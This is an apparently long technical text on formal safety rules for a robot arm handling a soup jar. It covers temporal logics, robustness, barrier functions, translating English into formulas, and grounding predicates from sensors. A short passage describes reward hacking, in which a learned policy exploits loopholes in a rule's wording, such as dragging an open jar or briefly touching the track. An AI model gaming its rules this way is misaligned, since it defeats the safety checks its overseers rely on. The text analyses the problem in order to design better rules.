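The first clause has a robustness of 70, the lowest value in the third column. The second clause has a robustness of 20, the lowest value in the last column. The robustness of the whole formula is the smaller of the two, so this trace satisfies the contact rule by 20 newtons.

That result applies to the sampled signal and may not hold for the hand between samples. *RTAMT* (2025), which presents a tool for calculating robustness while a robot runs, distinguishes signals sampled at a fixed period from signals that can change at any time. If a collision force peaks after 4 milliseconds, the peak can fall between samples taken every 50 milliseconds, and more easily between samples taken every 250. The program then misses the peak and reports a comfortable margin.

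### Newtons and metres in one minimum

A second rule might require the jar to stay at least 0.05 metres from the column above the laptop. If its closest approach is 0.12 metres, the margin is 0.07 metres. The robustness of both rules together is the minimum of 20 newtons and 0.07 metres, which the program calculates as 0.07. If the distances are in millimetres, the program takes the minimum of 20 and 70, which is 20. Changing the unit therefore changes the robustness of the same run and which rule appears closest to violation.

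*Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a mixed value has no direct physical interpretation, and that this limitation comes from standard STL robustness. The sign is unaffected, because a minimum is positive only if every part is positive. The problem matters when a program uses the size of the number, for example to rank test runs or reward a policy.

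The usual remedy is to divide each margin by a reference value. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) calls normalisation essential in practice. In its example, a robot must be beyond position 5 and have more than 30% battery. At position 6, the robustness is 1 whether the battery is at 31% or 100%.

Normalisation removes the units, but someone still has to choose the reference values, which means judging how much harm to a hand equals how much harm to a laptop. Dividing each margin by its own limit gives 0.14 for the hand (20/140) and 1.4 for the laptop (0.07/0.05), so the hand is closer to harm. Dividing the laptop's margin by the width of a one-metre table instead gives 0.07, which makes the laptop closer. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) describes a similar problem with a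 vehicle's speed and engine revolutions. Dividing a margin of 45 by a common range of 2,100 gave 0.02, which suggested a near-violation even though the speed was far from its limit.

A minimum also depends only on the worst moment, so one near miss and fifty equally close ones have the same robustness. *Quantitative temporal logic for safe and robust planning, learning, and control* (Ahmad, 2026) instead uses averages over all time points, designed so that the sign still shows whether the specification is met, and applies them to planning for a seven-joint KUKA arm. Averages give a planner more guidance, but the result is no longer a force in newtons that a safety engineer can compare with a limit.

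STL's greater precision about time and quantity also makes verification harder. Tumova and colleagues explain that verification is generally decidable for linear temporal logic but generally undecidable for STL, meaning that no algorithm can settle every STL case. Checking a single recorded trace is straightforward in both logics.

### Constraint sets and barrier functions

Control engineers often write a safety rule as a set of permitted states. They choose a function h(x) that is positive or zero inside the set and negative outside it. For the keep-out rule, h can be the signed distance between the jar and the column above the laptop.

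A barrier function adds a condition on how quickly h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The constant α sets how fast the robot may approach the boundary at a given distance. With α = 2 per second, a jar 0.3 metres from the column may approach it at up to 0.6 metres per second, and a jar 0.1 metres away at up to 0.2 metres per second. At the boundary, h may not fall. If the robot starts inside the set and always meets the condition, it never leaves the set. The condition applies to the present moment, so a controller can use it to choose the next motion.

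A constraint set depends only on the current state. Two moments with the same jar position and lid angle count as the same state, whatever happened before. For the lid rule, the engineer has to add a variable that records whether the lid has been closed. Because this variable jumps from 0 to 1, it doesn't fit a condition on dh/dt. In practice, an automaton can select the constraint. The permitted set contains only states with the jar on the table until the lid closes, and then the software drops that constraint.

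A barrier function alone can't require progress either. An arm that stands still in a permitted state complies indefinitely, provided that nothing else moves.

### Cost budgets in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. A safety rule can enter as a second number, a cost c_t at each step, with a limit d on its expected total:

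E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_H] ≤ d

For the contact rule, the cost could be 1 for every step in which the force exceeds its limit. The budget d then limits the total cost per run, averaged over many runs. With 20 steps per second and d = 0.1, a policy may exceed the force limit for half a second in one run out of a hundred, because 10 steps divided by 100 runs is 0.1. Only a budget of zero prohibits every violation, apart from events of probability zero.

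Huang and colleagues criticise accumulated costs because it is hard to use them to express rules that span several stages of a task. Adding the automaton's state to the robot's state solves this. Peng and colleagues show that the cost for the lid rule then depends only on the current combined state, as most learning algorithms require.

The cost is 1 at every step the automaton spends in the violated state, which it never leaves. The jar tasks last up to 2,000 steps, so lifting an open jar at step 100 would give a total cost of about 1,900, while lifting it at step 1,900 would give about 100, though the spill is the same. A training program that used this signal should apply the cost only at the step when the automaton enters the violated state.

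Robustness can also serve as the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, Li, Vasile and Belta (2017) trained a Baxter robot to put bread into a toaster. The formula required the arm never to hit the table or the toaster, to reach the slot eventually, to keep the gripper closed until then and to keep it open afterwards. They normalised the gripper's values to the scale of the other predicates so that all parts of the formula had equal weight in learning. The resulting policy satisfied the formula better than one trained with a hand-designed reward, whose outcome depended on three manually tuned weights.

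The planner by He and colleagues searched for a path that satisfied the formula. Training a policy with a formula as the reward only encourages the policy to satisfy it, so the robot still needs a monitor or filter while it operates.

### Rules in plain English

English can express all four rules, as well as "be careful near the laptop". It can also express the reasons for a rule. The English version of Peng and colleagues' jar rule includes the remark that lifting an open jar would spill the contents, which their formula omits. A person who read the remark would also know not to drag the open jar over a bump, but the formula permits this.

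English has no fixed procedure for deciding whether a trace complies with a specification. Two readers can interpret "before" or "near" differently, and the outputs of language models can also differ, even between two runs of the same model. English is therefore useful for instructing a VLA but not sufficient for judging whether its behavior complies.

Putting a safety rule in a policy's prompt as a precise formula has uneven effects and doesn't make the policy follow the rule precisely. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned VLAs with prompts that omitted the safety rule, stated it in English, or stated it as an LTLf formula. In the jar tasks, English reduced violations more than the formula did for all three models tested. In tasks with stacked objects, neither version helped consistently.

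### Which rules fit which language

In the table, "added variable" means a quantity that other software must calculate and supply to the formula. The last column lists what someone would still have to measure or establish.

| Requirement | LTLf | STL | Constraint set | Cost budget | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never enter a region | yes | yes | yes | yes, with budget zero | position of the laptop |
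| Close before lifting | yes | yes | added variable | added variable | hinge angle |
| Stop within 0.5 seconds | yes, counted in steps | yes | added variable | added variable | accurate time stamps |
| Eventually reach a goal | yes | yes | no | added variable | a record of the whole task |
| Touch no unlisted object | added variable | added variable | added variable | added variable | detection of every object |
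| Limit accumulated exposure | added variable | added variable | added variable | yes, on average | heat or force at the skin |
| Limit the probability of a violation | no | no | no | added variable | many runs or a model |
| Use no more force than needed | no | no | no | no | the force this lid requires |
| Do not cause harm | no | no | no | no | what would have happened otherwise |
| Touch only a person who wants it | added variable | added variable | added variable | added variable | the person's intention |

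### Unlisted objects and quantities that add up

An LTLf formula uses a fixed set of predicates, so it cannot refer directly to an object that appears during the run. The predicate "the arm is touching something that is not on the permitted list" avoids this problem by having other software check the objects. This works for contact because the software can judge each moment separately.

Propositional temporal logic fails when a rule requires tracking each object separately, as in "every object the arm releases must settle within five seconds". First-order temporal logic adds a way to say "for every object". With 30 objects, a monitor can run 30 copies of the rule's automaton, but a rule about ordered pairs of different objects needs 870. If a person puts down a hearing aid halfway through the task, the monitor must start a new copy without a record of the object's past. No general procedure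 can decide whether a set of first-order rules is free of contradictions. The monitor must also recognise the same object from one moment to the next, which is a problem of measurement rather than logic.

Chalupa and colleagues study a first-order logic in which "for every" and "there is" apply to times and signal values instead of objects. It can express a rule that a signal must settle at some level not specified in advance. In their example, the signal must enter a band of ±0.5 around any level within 10 time units and stay there for 8. In the best stretch of one trace, the signal varied by 1.25, so the robustness was 0.5 − 1.25/2, or −0.125. A similar rule could require the arm's force on a lid to become steady, whatever force the lid needs. However, a monitor generally can't efficiently check formulas about an unlimited future while the robot runs, so Chalupa and colleagues convert rules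 with a time limit into rules about the past.

Accumulated exposure is a simpler case. A robot that presses a hand with 130 newtons for ten minutes satisfies the contact rule throughout, because the formula has no running total. STL can limit a total if other software supplies it as a signal, as with the impulse on a jar lid. Some extensions of STL add sums and averages. For the hot jar, the relevant total is the heat that enters the skin, which neither the joint sensors nor an ordinary camera measures.

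Rules about places can multiply in the same way as rules about objects. Spatial logics add operators such as "somewhere within 10 centimetres" and "surrounded by", which would suit a rule that no spilled liquid may come near an electronic device. A program has to evaluate these operators at many locations. A space of one metre by one metre by half a metre, divided into one-centimetre cubes, has 500,000 locations, which requires 10 million evaluations per second at 20 steps per second. Each cube also needs a value, including those that the arm hides from the camera.

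### Probability

A trace either satisfies an LTLf formula or violates it. "The arm spills soup in fewer than one run in 10,000" describes a population of runs, so no single trace can satisfy or violate it. A cost budget comes close to expressing this requirement if the cost is 1 at the first violation and 0 at every other step, because the expected total cost is then the probability of a violation.

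Probabilistic logics state such limits directly. Tumova and colleagues describe versions of STL for uncertain signals, as well as PCTL, a branching-time logic whose formulas apply to a tree of possible executions. With PCTL, an engineer can specify the required behaviour of a robot whose sensors or motors are imprecise. But proving that the robot meets the limit requires a model that gives the probability of each next state. Nobody has such a model for a VLA, a glass jar and a person at the same table. Without one, the engineer has to estimate the probability from repeated runs, and the estimate applies only to conditions like those in the runs.

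### No more force than needed

A person closing a jar would understand the rule "don't press harder than you have to". The rule compares the force used in this run with the force in other runs that could have closed the same lid. A trace records only what happened in one run, so no formula about a single trace can express this comparison.

Hyperproperties are properties of sets of traces, where each trace records one run, so logics for them can refer to several runs at once. For example, a formula could require that the peak forces in any two runs that start alike and close the lid differ by at most 5 newtons. Checking this on 1,000 recorded runs means comparing 499,500 pairs, and proving it for all possible runs is much harder than proving an ordinary formula. A monitor with access only to the current run can't confirm it. A policy that always presses too hard can still satisfy the formula,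 because its peak forces are similar from run to run.

Measuring the force that latches the jar's lid is more useful than adopting a more expressive logic. If the measurement is 30 newtons, the rule becomes "while the arm closes the lid, the force is at most 35 newtons", which STL can express.

### Cause, blame and intent

If the person stumbles and falls against the gripper with a force of 300 newtons while the arm is standing still, the contact rule is violated because F exceeds 280. Most people would not blame the robot. Blame depends on whether the force would have stayed below the limit if the robot had acted differently, and determining that requires a model that can replay the event with another action.

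Benchmarks use simpler substitutes. Peng and colleagues do not hold a policy responsible for a violation that occurs before the arm first touches a task object, because such a violation reflects the initial scene. Their definition considers only the first violation, so taken literally it would also excuse any later ones, though they report that this case never arose in their runs. The rule would also wrongly hold the policy responsible if a person knocked over a jar after the arm had touched it.

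Huang and colleagues faced a similar question with raw food. Their tasks often begin with raw meat already touching a board or counter, so a policy can spread contamination simply by doing the task as demonstrated. They count this only under the contamination rule, not under the rules about starting an action safely, and treat it as a feature of the benchmark rather than a fault of the policy. For a safety case, it may be better to record every violation and assign blame separately, because a burn needs treatment whoever caused it, and exempting the robot too early can hide a hazard that a better design would have removed.

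Intent is easier to express in logic. The handover rule needed only one added predicate, which any of the formal languages can include. The difficulty is in determining the predicate's value from sensor data.

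## Where specifications come from and how anyone knows they are complete

LTLf and STL can express most of what the soup arm has to obey, but someone still has to choose the rules and write the formulas. An engineer can derive the rules from a hazard analysis, a language model can translate them from English into formulas, a program can infer them from demonstrations, and a regulator can revise them after seeing a robot break them. Each method tends to produce its own kind of error, and none can prove that the list of rules is complete.

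### Rules from a hazard analysis

A hazard analysis starts from a description of the machine, its task and the harm to avoid. In system-theoretic process analysis, a widely used method, engineers list the commands in a system and ask how each could cause harm: by being absent, by being present, by coming at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or by ending too soon or lasting too long. For the soup arm, they might find:

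- Lift the jar: dangerous before the lid is closed.
- Stop: dangerous if absent when a hand approaches.
- Grip the jar: dangerous if it ends before the jar stands on a surface.
- Press on the lid: dangerous if it continues until the glass cracks.

The first two findings lead to the lid rule and the distance rule. The other two are new, because none of the four rules covers a dropped jar or broken glass. The method suits learned policies because it doesn't depend on a list of component failures, and a VLA can lift an open jar while every component works as designed.

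The engineer then chooses predicates and thresholds and writes a formula for each finding. Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII, 2024) reports that experts did this for driving by translating hazardous traffic scenarios from English into STL, which gave a single meaning to descriptions that people could interpret differently.

The typical error is a wrong number. Kapoor (2025) warns in *Specification-Driven Planning for Safe Autonomy* that small inaccuracies in hand-written limits can make a robot too cautious or too permissive. For example, a tilt limit of 15 degrees for an open jar 8 centimetres wide is too loose if the soup stands 1 centimetre below the rim, because it spills at 14 degrees even without sloshing. If the soup stands 2 centimetres below the rim, the jar can tilt to about 26 degrees, so the same limit is too strict.

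### Translating English into temporal logic

A language model can translate a sentence into a formula, usually given a list of the predicates available on the robot. The translation involves finding the phrases that name conditions, connecting them with operators, and matching each phrase to a predicate. The typical error is a formula that parses but doesn't mean what the sentence means.

Reported accuracy depends on what counts as correct. Comparing text is simple, but it rejects "not eventually A" when the reference formula is "always not A", although the two are equivalent. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) therefore uses a language model to check whether each formula that doesn't match the reference exactly has the same meaning. A program can instead test logical equivalence by converting both formulas into automata and searching for a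 run that satisfies one and violates the other. A third method checks only whether the formula classifies sample traces correctly.

The most recent results use logical equivalence. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) tests commands for mobile robots, such as visiting one street while never entering a certain parking lot. It also presents a small translator that runs on a Raspberry Pi and can only produce valid formulas, but the translator was still wrong in 4.6% to 33.7% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

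Matching phrases to predicates is a separate source of error. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) first tested translators on sentences with placeholders such as "prop_1", then required the actual predicates, so that a translator had to recognise "glass for alcoholic beverage" as the robot's object "wine_glass". The accuracy of the best system, NL2TL, fell from 100% to about half. *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) later solved most of this problem on the same benchmark by training a model to choose the predicate first and then the objects it applies to.

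| Test | What counted as correct | Translator | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schön and colleagues: 678 commands with many place and object names | logical equivalence | Claude Opus 5.5 / GPT-6 Astra | 91.0% / 88.5% |
| Same study: 1,992 sentences with nested conditions | logical equivalence | Claude Opus 5.5 / GPT-6 Astra | 74.0% / 73.3% |
| Same study: 599 commands for a mine rover | logical equivalence | Claude Opus 5.5 / GPT-6 Astra | 97.2% / 96.2% |
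| English and colleagues: placeholders | logical equivalence | NL2TL | 100% |
| Same study: actual predicates | logical equivalence | NL2TL with a language model | 46.2–60.1% |
| Same study: actual predicates | right verdict on one good and one bad trace | NL2TL with a language model | 46.2–60.8% |
| English and colleagues: actual predicates | logical equivalence | GinSign | 93.4–98.3% |

Even the best figures are low for a set of safety rules. A model that translates each rule correctly 97.2% of the time, with independent errors, gets all the rules in a set of 20 right only 57% of the time. None of these tests covers robot arms or contact forces, although the mine rover's commands include a time limit, such as leaving a blast zone within 60 seconds. GinSign does not handle numbers or time bounds, so its accuracy does not apply to a contact rule with limits of 280 newtons and half a second.

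### A lid rule that permits a spill

"Never lift the jar before it is closed" has a correct translation with "once": always (if the jar is off the table, then once (the jar was closed)). The standard version of linear temporal logic has no operators for the past. A translator might replace "once" with "eventually":

always (if the jar is off the table, then eventually the jar is closed)

This formula parses, but it lets the arm lift the open jar as long as the arm closes the lid later. The table compares this formula with the correct one on three runs.

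| Run | Correct formula | Mistranslation |
|---|---|---|
| A: The arm closes the jar, then lifts it. | satisfied | satisfied |
| B: The arm lifts the open jar and never closes it. | violated | violated |
| C: The arm lifts the open jar, spills soup and then closes it. | violated | satisfied |

Simple automatic checks do not find the error. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, filtered out formulas that did not parse, that no run could satisfy or that every run would satisfy. The mistranslation passes all three checks, because run A satisfies it and run B violates it. Their translator, a fairly small model trained on requirements from 13 fields, produced formulas that parsed in 93.7% of cases and were equivalent to the reference in 27.8%. The filter caught only 28.4% of the wrong formulas. In a sample of 100 that it missed, 41 grouped the conditions wrongly and 28 used "until" in place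 of a related operator or the reverse.

Two sample traces can also miss the error. If the good trace is run A and the bad trace is run B, the mistranslation is scored as fully correct. An equivalence checker would find run C, but it needs the correct formula for comparison, and anyone who already had that formula would not need a translator.

A practical alternative is to generate several candidate formulas. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) keeps several grammatical readings of a sentence and gives each resulting STL formula a score. A program could look for a run, such as run C, that one candidate allows and another forbids, and ask a person whether the robot may behave that way. The person needs no knowledge of logic to answer, but the method fails if all the candidates contain the same mistake.

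### Inferring rules from demonstrations

A program can also infer a rule from recorded runs, often by taking a template such as "always (tilt ≤ p)" and finding the value of p that fits the recordings most closely. If a careful person never tilts the jar more than 9 degrees, the program returns 9, even if 14 would be safe. A limit of 14, or no limit, is consistent with the same recordings, so good demonstrations alone do not determine the rule. If no laptop was on the table during the demonstrations, they contain no evidence for the keep-out rule.

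Innes and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, argue that some rules, such as not moving fast near a fragile object, are easy to state but would take an enormous number of examples to learn. They therefore let a person add a temporal logic formula to a demonstration. For a pouring task on a PR2 robot, the added rule was not to tip the cup until it was close to the bowl.

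The program converts the formula into a penalty and trains the robot to keep both the penalty and the difference from the demonstration small. A motion is guaranteed to satisfy the rule only if its penalty is zero. The program also searches for slightly different object positions in which the robot would break the rule, and trains on those. In a simulated obstacle task, the average penalty on new cases was 0.0605 without the rule, 0.0272 with the rule, and 0.0192 with both the rule and the search.

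### SAFE-SMART: rules from a regulator

Sanano, An and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE-SMART*, propose a cycle between regulators, who set the rules, and designers, who train the policy:

1. The regulators write rules in English and translate them into STL by hand.
2. They collect traces of the policy, 100 simulated runs in each experiment. They treat the policy as a black box and need no access to the network.
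3. A program checks every trace against every rule and calculates its robustness.
4. The designers use the results to change the training reward and retrain the policy, and the regulators test it again.

The regulators receive two numbers besides the share of runs that satisfy a rule. The Total Robustness Value (TRV) is the sum of the robustness over all runs. The Largest Robustness Value (LRV) is, despite its name, the lowest robustness in any run. The method does not rank the rules.

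Sanano and colleagues tested it on the video game *Mario Kart* and on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, but not on a robot arm. In *Mario Kart*, the car had to stay below 900 metres per minute, return to the track within 60 time steps of leaving it, and finish a lap within 1,100 steps. The TurtleBot3 had to end sharp turns within 50 steps, reach its goal within 800 steps, and move away within 50 steps whenever it came within half a metre of an obstacle.

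| Rule | Runs that satisfied it | TRV | LRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car: speed limit | 30% → 83% | −13 → 1,008 | −12 → −10 |
| Car: return to track | 8% → 99% | −1,740 → 80 | −19 → −19 |
| Car: lap time | 86% → 100% | 86 → 100 | 0 → 1 |
| TurtleBot: sharp turns | 9% → 36% | −1.43 → −0.45 | −0.03 → −0.03 |
| TurtleBot: reach goal in time | 18% → 54% | −39.6 → −13.87 | −1.65 → −0.88 |
| TurtleBot: leave obstacles | 45% → 67% | 2.05 → 10.09 | −0.23 → −0.23 |

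All six improvements are statistically significant. In a demonstration with a physical TurtleBot in a small enclosure, the original policy failed to reach its goal and the retrained policy reached it.

However, the worst violation did not improve for three of the six rules. A positive total robustness can hide a severe violation, which matters more than the total when a robot works near people. For example, the figures for returning to the track are consistent with 99 runs at a robustness of 1 and one run at −19, for a total of 80.

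It is also unclear how much of the TurtleBot's improvement came from the safety feedback. Sanano and colleagues deliberately undertrained its original policy and gave the new one several hundred more training episodes. They did not compare the new policy with one that received the same extra training under the old reward.

The cycle allows regulators to change the rules between rounds, but in both experiments only the reward changed. A regulator who saw the soup arm drag the open jar and spill soup could add a rule against dragging. Rules written this way tend to cover only what has already gone wrong in the recorded runs. Sanano and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not suit rules about events that rarely or never occur in those runs.

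### Correct formulas that are still wrong

A formula can match its sentence exactly and still fail to prevent harm, for example because nobody thought of the hazard. Suppose the arm carries the closed jar around the laptop, catches the power cable and pulls the laptop to the floor. The arm has touched nobody, kept its distance, closed the lid and never carried the jar over the laptop, so it has obeyed all four rules, and verifying them would not have prevented the damage. *Safe-ROS* (2025) describes a formally verified safety function that stops a nuclear inspection robot near obstacles, but notes that a full safety argument must also define safe states, recovery procedures and fault tolerance.

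Rules can also conflict. Suppose the arm has stopped with the jar above the bare table because a person is close, and the person then slides the laptop under the jar. The arm cannot obey both the distance rule, which requires it to stay still, and the keep-out rule, which requires it to move the jar away.

In the car experiment, the penalty for speeding worked against the reward for fast laps. The regulators put safety first, and the designers reduced the pressure to drive fast. All the laps still met the time limit afterwards, so the rules were compatible and only the rewards had conflicted. A stricter time limit could have made the rules incompatible.

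A robot can satisfy many safety rules by doing nothing, which is why some VLA runs appear safe. Rules can even force a robot to do nothing. The French laboratory LAAS developed SMOF, a program that generates safety rules for robot monitors. SMOF also requires the rules to be permissive, meaning that the robot can still do useful work. According to LAAS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, this requirement is often why SMOF finds no solution. A later version helps engineers diagnose rules that are safe but too restrictive. LAAS has applied SMOF to a Kuka manufacturing robot, among others.

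Finally, a policy can exploit the wording of a rule. The rule about returning to the track lets the car drive across the grass for 59 steps, touch the track for one step and leave again. The lid rule lets the arm drag the open jar. Such loopholes are more likely to matter if the formula serves as the training reward, because training favours any behaviour that scores well. Manganaris and colleagues cite this problem, called reward hacking, as one reason conventional reward functions can lead to unsafe behaviour.

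### Checking a set of rules

Engineers can test a formula on traces for which they already know the right verdict. For the lid rule, these traces should include near misses such as run C, a lid that springs open again, and an open jar that the arm drags. The tests expose loopholes and mistranslations, but only in situations that someone thought to include, so a power cable that no engineer considered will go untested.

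A vacuity check finds rules that a run satisfies without testing them. For a rule of the form "always (if A, then B)", a program replaces B with "false" and checks the trace again. If the trace still satisfies the rule, A never occurred in the trace. For example, an arm that never lifts a jar vacuously satisfies the rule that the lid must be closed before lifting, so its run is no evidence that it closes jars before lifting them. The check doesn't show whether A is absent because the robot did nothing, the scene lacked the relevant object, or a sensor missed it. It also can't detect a missing rule.

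Checking that some run satisfies all the rules can miss conflicts between them. The distance rule and the keep-out rule, for example, are compatible as long as nobody moves the laptop. A stronger test, called realizability, checks whether the robot has a response that obeys every rule whatever the person does. This test would detect the conflict over the laptop, but a person who can do anything can also push a hand into a stationary gripper and break the contact rule. The engineer therefore has to add assumptions about people, and the test then misses every conflict that arises only when someone breaks those assumptions.

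Priorities determine what the robot does when rules conflict. If the distance rule ranks above the keep-out rule, the arm stays still with the jar over the laptop, which is sensible if the jar is closed. But under a strict ranking, coming one centimetre too close to a person outweighs any damage to the laptop. Weights avoid this, but like normalised robustness, they require someone to compare harm to a hand with harm to a laptop. Sanano and colleagues leave both ranking and weighting to future work.

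No check can establish that a set of safety rules covers every hazard. An engineer can only show that the rules cover every hazard identified in the analysis, by linking each one to at least one rule. A specification that lists permitted contacts and forbids all others depends less on the analysis, because it would rule out touching a power cable even if nobody had thought of the cable.

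## Predicates: deciding from sensor data whether a condition holds

A rule against touching the power cable works only if a program can tell when the arm touches it. Formal methods usually assume that it can. In the standard model that Manganaris and colleagues describe, a labelling function maps every state of the world to the set of predicates that are true in it. A robot has only sensor readings, so someone has to write a procedure, called the predicate's grounding, that turns those readings into "true" or "false". The monitor applies its formula to the grounding's output, so a wrong output can produce a wrong verdict even if the formula is correct.

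### Stable grasp

Huang and colleagues evaluate their predicates 20 times per second on data from a simulator. They determine in three stages whether a grasp is stable:

1. At least two separate parts of the fingers touch the object in the same step, and the fingers have closed past a set position.
2. This holds for the same object for five steps in a row, or a quarter of a second. The end of a grasp also takes five steps to register, so a contact that flickers for one step changes nothing.
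3. At every step, the program compares the object's position and orientation in the gripper with those one step earlier. The grasp is stable if the object has shifted by less than 3 centimetres and turned by less than 0.3 radians (17 degrees).

The predicate compares each step only with the previous one, so one harmless shift in the grip counts as a single fault. However, it misses slow slipping, because its limit of 3 centimetres per twentieth of a second equals 60 centimetres per second. A wet jar that slides through the fingers at 10 centimetres per second moves only 5 millimetres per step, so its grasp counts as stable until the jar leaves the gripper. A second limit, on the total shift since the grasp began, would detect this.

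### Jar closed

Peng and colleagues read the angle of the lid's hinge and define "closed" as "not open", so the result depends on the angle at which "open" begins. Huang and colleagues count an appliance door as closed if it is within 5% of its range of motion from fully shut. For a jar lid 8 centimetres wide that swings through 180 degrees, 5% is 9 degrees, which leaves a gap of about 1.3 centimetres at the front, enough for soup to escape. A limit of 1 degree reduces the gap to 1.4 millimetres, but the hinge angle still doesn't show whether the latch has caught.

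Other predicates in the same benchmark are looser than their names suggest. An object counts as "dropped" only if it is within 5 centimetres of the floor, so a closed jar that falls onto the table and lands upright breaks no rule. Liquid counts as "spilled" only once more than 15% of it has left the container, so a robot can lose 75 millilitres from half a litre of soup without it counting as a spill.

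### Forbidden contact

Huang and colleagues take every contact that involves the arm or the held object and exclude those on a list of permitted contacts. They also exclude contacts that existed at the start of the run, until the two bodies separate. Any other contact is forbidden, and it counts as a violation if it lasts more than 20 steps (one second).

This grounding does not take force into account, so an arm that leans lightly against a cupboard for 1.1 seconds violates the rule, while an arm that strikes the laptop hard and bounces off after half a second does not. The grounding would be useless for contact with a person, because the calculated force on a hand peaks within 14 milliseconds of first touch. The contact rule needs a force threshold and no waiting period.

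### Where the thresholds come from

Only some of these numbers have a basis in data. In recorded runs, Huang and colleagues found that noise lasted one or two steps and real periods of stability lasted at least seven, so a waiting period of five steps separates the two. Contact durations showed no such gap, so they chose 20 steps, the 90th percentile of the durations they measured, as a matter of policy. They matched the speed and distance limits to the scale of the simulator's physics and inspected the results on rendered runs.

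They then checked the monitor on human demonstrations. On RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, it flagged 0.73% of rule instances (one rule applied to one run), compared with 6.6% for learned policies. On the simpler LIBERO tasks, the figures were 0.10% and 0.8%. If the monitor's flags had come mostly from noise, it would have flagged far more of the demonstrations. A rate of zero would also have been suspicious, because people sometimes hit cupboards during these tasks too.

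The reviewer confirmed 100 of the monitor's verdicts, which included all 81 alarms from the demonstrations but only 19 of the many cases the monitor had passed. On RoboCasa365, 73 violations at a rate of 0.73% imply about 10,000 rule instances, and the reviewer checked nine of those that had passed. Even if the 19 passed cases were a random sample, the result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with the monitor having missed violations in almost 15% of the cases it passed.

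The reviewer also saw the monitor's verdict and a timeline of its predicates next to the video, which made each verdict easier to understand but may have encouraged agreement. The audit included no runs by learned policies, which can fail in ways that human operators rarely do. A stronger test would have people mark violations in randomly chosen policy runs before seeing the monitor's output.

Huang and colleagues also varied seven thresholds one at a time. Only the tolerance for forbidden contact affected any verdicts. Raising it from 20 to 40 steps cut agreement with the reviewer from 100% to 75%, presumably because a quarter of the audited cases were contacts lasting between one and two seconds.

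This shows that a tolerance of 40 steps is too lenient, but not that 20 is strict enough. The audit included only violations that the monitor found with a tolerance of 20 steps. A harmful contact that lasted 15 steps would have been left out, so the audit couldn't show the benefit of a stricter setting that detected it. The six thresholds that had no effect may also matter on other data. For example, the slip limit makes no difference if nothing slips slowly in the demonstrations.

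### From simulator state to sensors

All of these groundings require exact positions, velocities and contacts, which no physical robot has access to. Huang and colleagues name force sensing as the replacement for contact and grasps, tracking for positions and the state of doors, and recognition for properties such as "fragile". They give no error rates for these and say that a real deployment would have to measure how perception errors affect the monitor. The table applies their list to the soup arm.

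| Predicate | In the simulator | On a physical arm | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable grasp | finger contacts, exact pose of the jar | finger width, touch sensors, camera tracking | fingers hide the jar; jitter in the tracker looks like slipping |
| Jar closed | hinge angle | camera, or a switch in the latch | steam or fingers cover the hinge; an unlatched lid looks closed |
| Forbidden contact | list of touching bodies | joint torques or a force sensor, plus a camera to identify the object | friction in the joints hides light touches; the force has no label |
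| Soup above the laptop | object names and positions | object recognition and depth cameras | one wrong label lasts for the whole run |

Thresholds that work in a simulator may fail on hardware. Huang and colleagues count a released object as settled only if it moves at less than 0.05 metres per second, or 2.5 millimetres per step. Suppose a camera tracker measures the position of a motionless jar with random errors of standard deviation 2 millimetres along one axis. The difference between two readings then has a standard deviation of 2.8 millimetres, so the jar appears to exceed the limit in 38% of steps. Measuring movement over half a second raises the limit to 25 millimetres, far above the measurement error, but delays the decision by half a second.

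Sensors also differ in delay. If camera images take 150 milliseconds to process and joint readings arrive immediately, an arm that lifts the jar 100 milliseconds after closing it appears to lift an open jar. The monitor has to match readings by when they were measured, which means waiting for the slowest sensor.

A vision-language model can judge predicates from images. *SkillWrapper* (2025) uses one on two physical robots for predicates such as "Closed" and "HeldByRobot", and traces how predicates that the model classifies poorly harm the robots' planning. For a single jar, a switch in the latch would detect "Closed" more reliably, but a VLA that handles many kinds of jar would need a switch in each.

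### How small errors add up

Suppose the predicate "closed" is read 20 times per second, and 1% of the readings are wrong in either direction. The effect of these errors on the lid rule depends on the formula.

Under the specification "on the table until closed", one false "closed" is enough to make the monitor miss a spill. If the arm spends five seconds at the open jar before lifting it, the monitor takes 100 readings. The probability that at least one of them is a false "closed" is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

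The stricter formula, "always (on the table or closed)", is instead prone to false alarms. If the arm carries a closed jar for ten seconds, a single false "open" among 200 readings raises an alarm, and the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%.

Both calculations assume that errors are independent, meaning that one wrong reading doesn't make the next more likely to be wrong. Under that assumption, a waiting period almost eliminates the problem, because the probability of five wrong readings in a row is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. But steam on a lens takes longer than a twentieth of a second to clear, so it can cause several wrong readings in a row. The last row of the table keeps the error rate at 1% but assumes that errors come in bursts of ten readings, with each burst starting independently of the others.

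| Errors in "closed" | "Until": open jar lifted, violation missed | "Always": closed jar carried, false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| independent, no waiting period | 63% | 87% |
| independent, five-step waiting period | about 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 50 million |
| bursts of ten, five-step waiting period | 10% | 18% |

The waiting period removes none of the bursts, because each lasts longer than five steps. To predict how a monitor will perform, an engineer therefore needs to know the average error rate, how long errors last, and whether they coincide with dangerous moments, as they do when the gripper hides the lid while closing it.

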